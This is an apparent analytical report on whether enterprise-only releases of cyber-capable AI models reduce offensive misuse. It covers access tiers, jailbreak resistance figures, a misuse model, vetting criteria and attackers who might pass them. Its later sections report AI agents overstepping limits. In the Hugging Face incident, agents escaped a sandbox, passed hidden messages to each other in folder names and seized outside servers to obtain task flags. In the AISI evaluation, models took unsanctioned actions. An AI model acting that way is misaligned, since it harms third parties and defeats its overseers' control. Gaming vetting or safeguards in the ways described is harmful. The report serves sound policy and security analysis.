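# Does Restricting Cyber-Capable AI Models to Vetted Organisations Reduce Offensive Misuse?

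## What is an enterprise-only release of a cyber-capable model?

A cyber-capable AI model can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Such models became commercial products in 2026. In an enterprise-only release, the developer offers the model, or the version with the fewest restrictions, only to organisations it has approved. OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers most relevant to this question. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had described "selective access" as a strategy the leading laboratories were converging on.

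### Flaws, exploits and why intent is hard to read

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. One example is CVE-2026-15903 (its identifier in the public catalogue of known flaws), which OpenAI found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that when V8 translated JavaScript into faster machine code, it skipped a safety check on converting values to integers. As a result, an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might assume the position was inside the list and skip the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the list, and perhaps run their own code.

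An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of such a flaw. Here it would be a web page that triggers the mistake and then uses the exposed memory. Attackers often chain exploits together. V8 keeps its memory inside a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain damage, so an attacker would generally need a second flaw to get out. OpenAI's model found one of those too. Until Google learned of the problem, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker (the word also refers to an exploit of one). Zero-days can last a long time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

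OpenAI reported the V8 flaw and Google fixed it. A criminal group that wanted to use the flaw would also have started by searching the code for mistakes. Defenders may even write exploits, as criminals do, because someone with hundreds of suspected bugs needs to know which ones are dangerous. The difference comes afterwards, when the defender reports the flaw and the criminal uses the exploit on somebody else's machine. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in. The word "my" is weak evidence of ownership, since much important software is open source and anyone can paste it in. Refusing all such requests would hamper defenders, but granting them all would help attackers, so trusted-access programmes try to distinguish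 between the two based on who is making the request and what work they do.

### What hosting makes possible

These are all hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the model's parameters, the file of numbers that determines how it responds. Developers of open-weight models publish that file. Anyone can then run the model privately or retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back.

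Hosting a model lets the developer intervene at several points. On Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, classifiers (separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse) screen the traffic. When they detect a risky cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The company also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many separate requests. Anthropic couldn't enforce any of this on a copy running on a customer's own computers. Even the most trusted customers use a remote service with more permissive settings rather than receiving a copy.

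### The releases of 2026

OpenAI was the first to restrict access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, noted that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February, was the first that OpenAI had classed as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous capabilities. On 5 February OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which required checks on identity and trust for riskier security work and offered more permissive models by invitation only. By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

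Anthropic was more restrictive in April, when it announced that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. It gave access to its partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed.

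One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards it now called robust enough. It also released Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, which is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how recently the company had judged no existing safeguard sufficient. Timing and wording may explain some of the change, since Anthropic had been working on the classifiers for months, but the two statements are hard to reconcile. The US government was apparently uneasy too, and it blocked the software within days, then eased the ban for some "trusted" American firms two weeks later, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Both models later returned.

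In August OpenAI reorganised its programme under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research, which at that point meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

September brought the most capable public release of the series. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, above High, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

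- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general statement of the goal.

OpenAI's evidence mainly concerns the zero-day condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers were in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the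 browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

Two days after that announcement, OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The model's Critical rating describes what it can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI released it despite that rating because it separately judged that the safeguards would stop the public from using those capabilities.

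On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. In the most recent step, on 5 November, OpenAI introduced a version of Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tooling. OpenAI also rates this model Critical, and first offered it to a select group within Daybreak Red.

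### Withholding a model, or reserving the permissive version

"Restricted access" refers to two rather different practices. In April Anthropic withheld a whole model, Mythos Preview, from everyone except approved organisations, so an outsider had to gain access through one of them or steal the model from Anthropic. Since June the usual practice has been to release the model to everyone with safeguards and reserve a more permissive version for approved users. Outsiders can now use much the same model, and the barrier to misuse is a set of trained refusals and classifiers.

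That gives attackers a use for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests so that the safeguards fail. A jailbreak was useless against a model the attacker could not reach, but a good one against Fable 5 would yield something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic's public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial session. Anthropic thinks that preventing jailbreaks completely is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and has classifiers as a further layer of protection. Vetting therefore keeps a capability away from attackers only if the public version's safeguards also hold.

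OpenAI combines the two practices. It withholds GPT-6 Cyber from the public entirely but openly sells the general model that GPT-6 Cyber is based on.

A narrower kind of access gives customers the results of a model's work without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model. The company's Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of findings with suggested patches, and the customer cannot ask for an exploit. A list of unpatched flaws would still interest an attacker if the code also ran on other people's machines.

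### Who can get what

Only the upper tiers are strictly enterprise-only. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page and OpenAI's Daybreak overview. The section on vetting covers the requirements for each tier.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Anyone | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
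| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, standard | Anyone | Code review, patching, threat modelling |
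| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | The newest security-tuned model |

Anthropic has widened access, while OpenAI has narrowed it. An independent researcher on a paid Claude plan can now apply for a Mythos model with some of its safeguards relaxed, which was not possible in April. OpenAI's August announcement offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals, but its current rules give individuals no way to apply for Red. OpenAI had also said that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra for advanced defensive work, but Astra still keeps its standard safeguards for them.

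The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the uses open to any user, and malware analysis and exploit validation as work that classifiers may interrupt. The restrictions on public users therefore apply mostly to turning flaws into weapons rather than to finding them. This is sensible because every programmer needs to find flaws, but it also leaves the opening stage of an attack fairly accessible to someone who claims the code as their own.

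### How wide the gap is

For the August launch, OpenAI built a test of how often a model responds to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model. The previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers with approved access had complained about its refusals. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a sample request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome.

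In the same test, the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, added little for exploit development. It removes the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0% because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Individuals can get access to Blue but cannot apply for Red, so the label "enterprise-only" is nearly accurate, at least for exploit development.

These percentages measure willingness, not skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of exploit writing. But on the harder ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access scored higher under the standard limits, and Sol also scored higher at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. So in August OpenAI was mostly reserving a willingness to do work that the public model already had much of the ability to do. The 1.5% figure also doesn't measure how much a patient attacker could extract from Sol by splitting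 a job into innocent-looking pieces, because OpenAI designed the test to measure refusals of plainly advanced requests.

### What the developers hope to achieve

Both companies give two reasons for restricting access. They want to keep offensive capability away from people who would misuse it, and to give it to defenders first so they can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic described Project Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time". OpenAI wrote in August that defenders had a narrowing window to prepare.

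Keeping attackers out works only while they lack access to both the model and an equivalent, but giving defenders time can succeed even if attackers catch up, provided defenders have used that time. Anthropic expected attackers to catch up. In June, it thought many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

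The aims also conflict over how many users to approve. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools for defence to keep pace. It started with roughly 50 in April. Each further approval helps a defender but also adds an account that an attacker could steal, borrow or obtain by lying.

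## What would count as a reduction in misuse, and what has been observed?

Restricting a model reduces misuse if fewer attacks happen than would have happened without the restriction. Nobody can observe the attacks that didn't happen, so any answer involves guesswork, but researchers can split the guess into smaller ones that evidence can inform.

Suppose a developer releases a cyber-capable model to everyone with no safeguards. Call the attacks that this release makes possible 100%, leaving out any that the same people would have managed with older tools. Now suppose the developer offers the model only to approved customers instead. How many of those attacks still happen depends on three shares:

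- L (leakage) is the share of the attacks whose authors get access anyway, for example by deceiving the people who do the vetting.
- D (detection) is the share of those leaked-access attacks that monitoring stops.
- S (substitution) is the share of the excluded attackers who find an equally good substitute, such as another company's model.

The share of attacks that remains is then:

L(1 − D) + (1 − L)S

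For illustration, suppose L is 0.05, D is 0.5 and S is 0.2. Leaked access contributes 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and substitutes contribute 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. That leaves 21.5% of the attacks, so the restriction has prevented nearly four-fifths of them. If only S changes, to 0.9, substitutes contribute 85.5% and the total rises to 88%. The restriction then prevents only about one attack in eight, even though the vetting and monitoring are as good as before.

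### Why substitution matters most

S has the largest effect on the total because it applies to everyone the developer keeps out, which is nearly everyone if vetting works at all. In the first example, the total is 21.5%. Perfect monitoring would lower it only to 19%, and doubling the leakage would raise it to 23%, but raising S from 0.2 to 0.3 would bring it to 31%.

If anything, the formula overstates the restriction's effect, because it assumes that attackers caught by monitoring give up, when they could look for a substitute like anyone else. If they find one at the same rate as other attackers, the remaining share becomes S + L(1 − D)(1 − S). The two examples then give 22% and about 90%, close to the earlier results, but in this version the total can never fall below S, however good the vetting is. S is best read as an average, because someone with a weaker model might complete half as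 many attacks or pick easier targets.

S also tends to rise with time, because other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic guessed that this would take 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to OpenAI's. If S rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 over a year (invented numbers again) and attackers were equally active throughout, about 55% of that year's attacks would remain. The restriction would prevent most attacks in the first month but few in the twelfth, so any estimate of the reduction needs a date.

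### Counting attacks and counting harm

The formula also gives every attack the same weight. Suppose 100 attackers each carry out one attack, five of them do 80% of the damage, and the other 95 do equal shares of the rest. A restriction that stops 90 of those 95 and none of the five would cut attacks by 90% but damage by only about 19%.

Real attacks vary widely in scale, which a count of operations doesn't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In what would count as a single operation, one of them used Claude to help break into a software company and then took data from thousands of its customer organisations.

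The most dangerous attackers may also be the hardest to affect, because an intelligence agency can probably buy or build a substitute. That would make S higher for the group that does much of the harm. But small actors also do harm. In the same report, Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. Stopping people like that would be worthwhile even if every government had its own tools.

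### Compared with what?

The 100% in the formula stands for a model that anyone can use without safeguards. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a more realistic alternative to enterprise-only release is public release with safeguards, and using that as the baseline changes the answer a great deal.

The table below extends the first example. It assumes, using invented numbers, that a release without safeguards would enable 1,000 attacks, that the public version's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and that 20% of people who fail to get what they want find a substitute.

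| Arrangement | Attacks that happen |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model without safeguards | 1,000 |
| Everyone gets it with safeguards; nobody gets a permissive version | 280 |
| Everyone gets it with safeguards; approved customers get a permissive version | 291 |
| Only approved customers get the model at all | 215 |

Withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, prevents 785 attacks compared with a release without safeguards, and 65 compared with a safeguarded public release, a reduction of 23%. If S is 0.9 instead of 0.2, the 23% reduction shrinks to about 3%, because the safeguards and the restriction both push attackers towards substitutes that are just as good.

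Since June the usual arrangement has been the one in the third row. In this example it is slightly worse than having no permissive version, because a few attackers get hold of approved accounts and use them to do things the public safeguards would have blocked. OpenAI accepted in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, and justified them by the benefit to defenders. Reserving GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved customers therefore very likely reduces misuse compared with selling it to everyone. Compared with selling it to no one, it probably increases misuse a little, unless defenders use it to fix enough flaws to make up the difference.

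### What Anthropic found on its own models

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's September report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in the report's cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the Claude model families that Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Across all seven kinds of misuse in the report, which include scams and weapons development, the only case involving Fable or Mythos was one of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model without permission).

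That is what one would expect to see if the restriction worked. Unfortunately it is also what one would expect for several other reasons.

Fable was public, so customer vetting cannot explain its clean record. Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. Vetting could have affected only the Mythos models' record, and by June Anthropic had approved about 200 organisations to use them. With so few organisations, most of them large companies or maintainers of critical software, even careless vetting might have let in no attackers.

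Attackers also had little time to misuse Fable 5. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reports that the government's block left every customer without Fable 5 only days after the launch. *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) dates the suspension to 12 June, and *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide at the start of July. The public therefore had it for roughly nine of the 39 weeks that the report covers, while Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models were on sale throughout. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month, and because investigations also take time, a similar one that began on Fable in August might not have come to light before the report closed.

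The observed cases also leave out any misuse that Anthropic didn't notice. An attacker who used Mythos through a real security company's account, on work that resembled that company's own, would be among the hardest to spot. Anthropic has missed intrusions in its own test records before. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases where Claude had got into real computer systems, and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic could presumably also miss an intrusion by a customer who is trying to hide it.

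Finally, Anthropic sells the products it is reporting on, and outsiders can't check its finding against the account records. The company says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, not typical. It has published much that is embarrassing, including serious intrusions carried out with its public models, so there's no particular reason to think it is hiding a Mythos case. But its statement that it found none is weaker evidence than the same statement from an auditor would be.

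The cases of misuse on public models may be more informative than the absence of cases on restricted ones. One Chinese-speaking group had Claude work continuously through the software of network appliances and got more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Most of the attacks were more familiar and relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic concluded that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Attackers therefore didn't need a Mythos-class model for much of the crime in the report, and keeping one from them would have prevented few of these attacks.

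One case suggests that access restrictions can keep criminals from using a model. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed, but the group continued its attacks with the models it could access.

### The 832 banned accounts

An earlier Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives some idea of the trend before Mythos Preview. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Writing malware was the most common use it highlighted, found in 560 accounts. Only 54 used the model for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

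They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. Because the points are added, an account could score fairly high without any known victim, so the score measures how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

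Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers only a subset of banned accounts, those with enough detail to match against the catalogue. Attackers who did little or hid their activity well are probably under-represented. The study can show that the mix of activity within this group became more serious, but not how common misuse was or whether attacks outside Anthropic's view were increasing.

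It also provides no direct evidence about restricted models, since everyone in it used generally available ones. But it is a reason to be careful with before-and-after comparisons. Misuse was apparently getting more serious before Anthropic restricted anything, so a rise in attacks after April 2026 wouldn't prove that the restriction had failed. Attacks might have risen faster without it.

The study also shows that the number of techniques an account uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from the catalogue, but several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction, a capability the catalogue has no entry for.

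### Other developers, and approved users

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published anything comparable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but that total combines cyber attacks with scams and influence operations. In October 2025, OpenAI saw attackers using AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new offensive abilities, but that was before any of the models it has since restricted. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and influence operations. Its reports from June (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*) and October (*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*) each describe two influence operations. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* mentions that Google spotted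 malware that used AI to adapt in the middle of an attack, but this finding covers only one technique and doesn't indicate how often criminals use it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have reported a case of an approved customer deliberately using a permissive version in an attack. In early October, none of the recent headlines on OpenAI's *Security* news page was about a Daybreak user doing this. This is mildly reassuring, but a company might close such an account without announcing it, and GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable of these models, has been available for only a month.

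Approved testers have caused harm without meaning to. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber evaluation with the models' classifiers switched off and internet access deliberately on. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) said GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events and another laboratory's models for the rest. In one of the two, Sol put attack code on the public internet, but the setup didn't work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions in the same evaluation. The clean record in Anthropic's September report therefore applies to malicious users, not to everything Mythos did.

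Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them some. The made-up name of a target in one exercise happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the year's evaluation incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests.

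### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No customer or outside tester was involved.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents attempting the tasks were supposed to have no internet connection and no contact with each other, but they could install software through an internal server that was connected to the internet. They found flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet, and left each other messages in its folder names. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with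 reduced safeguards.

Agents working on the unsolved tasks then looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. By the next day agents had exploited two zero-days and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level control in several clusters of machines. Most of them had already worked out the flag from published code. OpenAI later examined their reasoning and found that they carried on because they assumed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

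Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the activity to its own agents the next day. It made its involvement public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Restricting customers could not have prevented this incident, because the model had never been released to anyone. The formula also leaves it out, because it counts only the attacks that a release makes possible. Better isolation, earlier monitoring and the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products might have helped. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

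## Does vetting customers keep attackers out?

Vetting affects L, the leakage share in the formula above, because it determines which attackers can get approved accounts of their own. It probably works well against people who want to stay anonymous or who have no security work to show. It should work much less well against people who are good at security and also break into other people's systems. Anthropic has described several such people.

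### Applying to Anthropic

A six-person penetration-testing firm might want Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Under the rules Anthropic published in October, an administrator applies through an online portal, using the firm's own business account. The administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, describes what the firm does and how it would use Claude, and proves their own identity with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie.

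The administrator then attests that the firm has security controls, including phishing-resistant sign-in, firm-managed devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic can enforce some of these through account settings, but it seems to rely on the firm's word for the background checks.

Next the firm has to show that it really does offensive security work. One of these is enough, if it is in the firm's own name:

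- authority to assign CVE numbers to newly found flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for finding a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST or CHECK

A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

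For an in-house red team (employees who attack their own company's systems to test them), the company instead provides evidence of its security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug-bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to show the team's skill, for example through certifications or conference talks. Government red teams provide most of the same information.

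Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing reviews. A firm that already qualifies for the lower tier gets access to that tier while it waits. Approval initially covers only work on the firm's own systems. A penetration-testing firm presumably applied to use the permissive version for clients, which requires a second approval and a company officer's sign-off. This takes about another week.

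An approved firm can add up to 75 people from the team it named. In its rules, Anthropic doesn't mention checking each person's identity, so it appears to vet the organisation and leave it to vet its own staff.

The other two tiers differ mainly in how much evidence Anthropic wants:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration; description of security work | The same, plus proof of offensive security work | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
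| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None set |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

An individual can get Defense Access by providing a photo ID, describing their work and attesting to basic account security. For Specialized Access, the strictest tier, Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic doesn't say what the government looks for or whether it can veto an applicant. Government agencies can presumably consult criminal and intelligence records that a company can't see, so this would be the only tier where reviewers might know more about an applicant than what is public or what the applicant told them.

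### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI is stricter about individuals' accounts and discloses less about how it judges organisations. According to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, individuals applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in, before they can start identity verification. Passing verification doesn't guarantee approval, and people in some regions can't apply.

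Any user in an organisation can start an application to OpenAI, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Governments apply separately. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the work it wants to do, and "verification or trust information". It weighs identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security community. That last factor seems to favour useful applicants, who aren't necessarily trustworthy. A large contract doesn't guarantee access.

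Daybreak Red requires separate approval and stronger verification than Blue, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI's public guide doesn't list the proofs it accepts for Red, cap the number of users or give a target review time. This gives an attacker less information to prepare with than Anthropic's published list does, but it also means outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is. A rejected individual may never learn why, because OpenAI's support staff can't give details of the checks behind a verification decision. They can't override the decision either.

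Vetting also depends on the software that runs it. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI reports a technical error in its verification process. It corrected the error, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and invited their owners to reapply. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the error let in people who should have failed verification. If it did, the damage was probably limited, because Blue added little for exploit development in OpenAI's August test.

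### What the checks can establish

Both companies collect good evidence about who an applicant is. Anthropic also asks for proof of competence, such as certifications and vulnerabilities credited to the applicant, and for a track record, such as past clients.

Intent is much harder to check. An applicant describes their own plans, and an attacker can describe the same plans as a defender. A track record gives some indirect evidence, because a firm with ten years of clients has a lot to lose if Anthropic catches it misusing the model. But competence is close to useless as evidence of good intentions, since a skilled attacker has it too. Requiring it does keep out beginners. It also means that any attackers who do get through will tend to be more capable than the ones who failed, and a few capable attackers can do most of the damage.

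A review before approval also cannot establish what the customer will do six months later. The firm might change owners or lose its best clients, and its staff will change regardless. After approval, the developers rely on terms of use and monitoring.

Many of the requirements, such as hardware keys, short-lived API keys and company-controlled devices, make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account but reveal very little about the person who opened it.

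### Three attackers with plausible credentials

Anthropic's September report describes several attackers who had some of the credentials that reviewers look for. Anthropic doesn't report that any of them applied for approval or received it, so the claims below about whether they would have been approved are inferences from the published requirements.

The Chinese-speaking group that collected more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month probably worked from Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of its operators as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another, QiAnXin. Meanwhile, the group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It stole students' personal data in bulk from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems.

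An honest application from Changsha would probably have failed on location alone. Anthropic restricts where people may use Claude, and the September report mentions bans on other actors in China and Iran for breaking that rule. A similar student in a country Anthropic serves might have done well. They would have had a real ID, relevant studies and an internship to describe when applying for Defense Access. Red Team Access would have required an organisation, but the group was finding unknown flaws in security products. If it had set up a company and reported one of those flaws to the manufacturer, it might have earned the company a CVE credit, which is one of the harder proofs to supply, and kept the other flaws for attacks.

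Anthropic's list of criteria seems to have a weakness, because a small firm with one recent CVE credit can skip the year of registration, certified testers and evidence of a client that it would otherwise need. Anthropic warns that meeting the published criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer might still be suspicious of a new company with one credit and no customers.

A second case involves bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic reports that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who took data from thousands of a software company's customers also claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. The attacker said the payments came from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had a genuine record of finding and reporting flaws, supported by payments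 from two companies.

Anthropic explicitly offers Defense Access to bug-bounty hunters and lets applicants link to bounty profiles as evidence, so the attacker's profile could have helped them. The photo ID requirement would have been a bigger obstacle, because an extortionist has good reason not to give a real name to a company that shares intelligence with the authorities. Red Team Access would also have required them to have a company.

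Surveillance vendors are in some ways the hardest case for vetting, because they can be real businesses with offices, engineers and government clients. They include makers of commercial spyware, which is software for monitoring people's phones and computers that private firms sell, nominally only to governments. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account being used to build a surveillance platform for profiling social-media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It concluded that the work was done by, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company. The operator fed Claude posts in batches of about 25 and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The operation also had more than 255 fake social-media accounts, apparently for later use.

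None of this involved writing exploits, so a permissive cyber model would have added little to this project. But S2T's suspected business goes further. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on a company brochure it had obtained, which described a chain of services from infiltrating private chat groups to phishing and compromising devices. Anthropic found the operation at a pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used those later steps against real targets.

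A vendor like this could probably supply a registration number and a company address, name a technical team, and perhaps get a reference from a government client. It might also have a security certificate. But a reviewer who searched for S2T's name would quickly find the Forbidden Stories investigation. Anthropic believes the operator was building systems under several brand names, and an application under an unfamiliar one would be harder to connect to that reporting. The vendor might also sincerely regard its work as legitimate because its customers are governments, but it would still have to explain how its targets had authorised the work.

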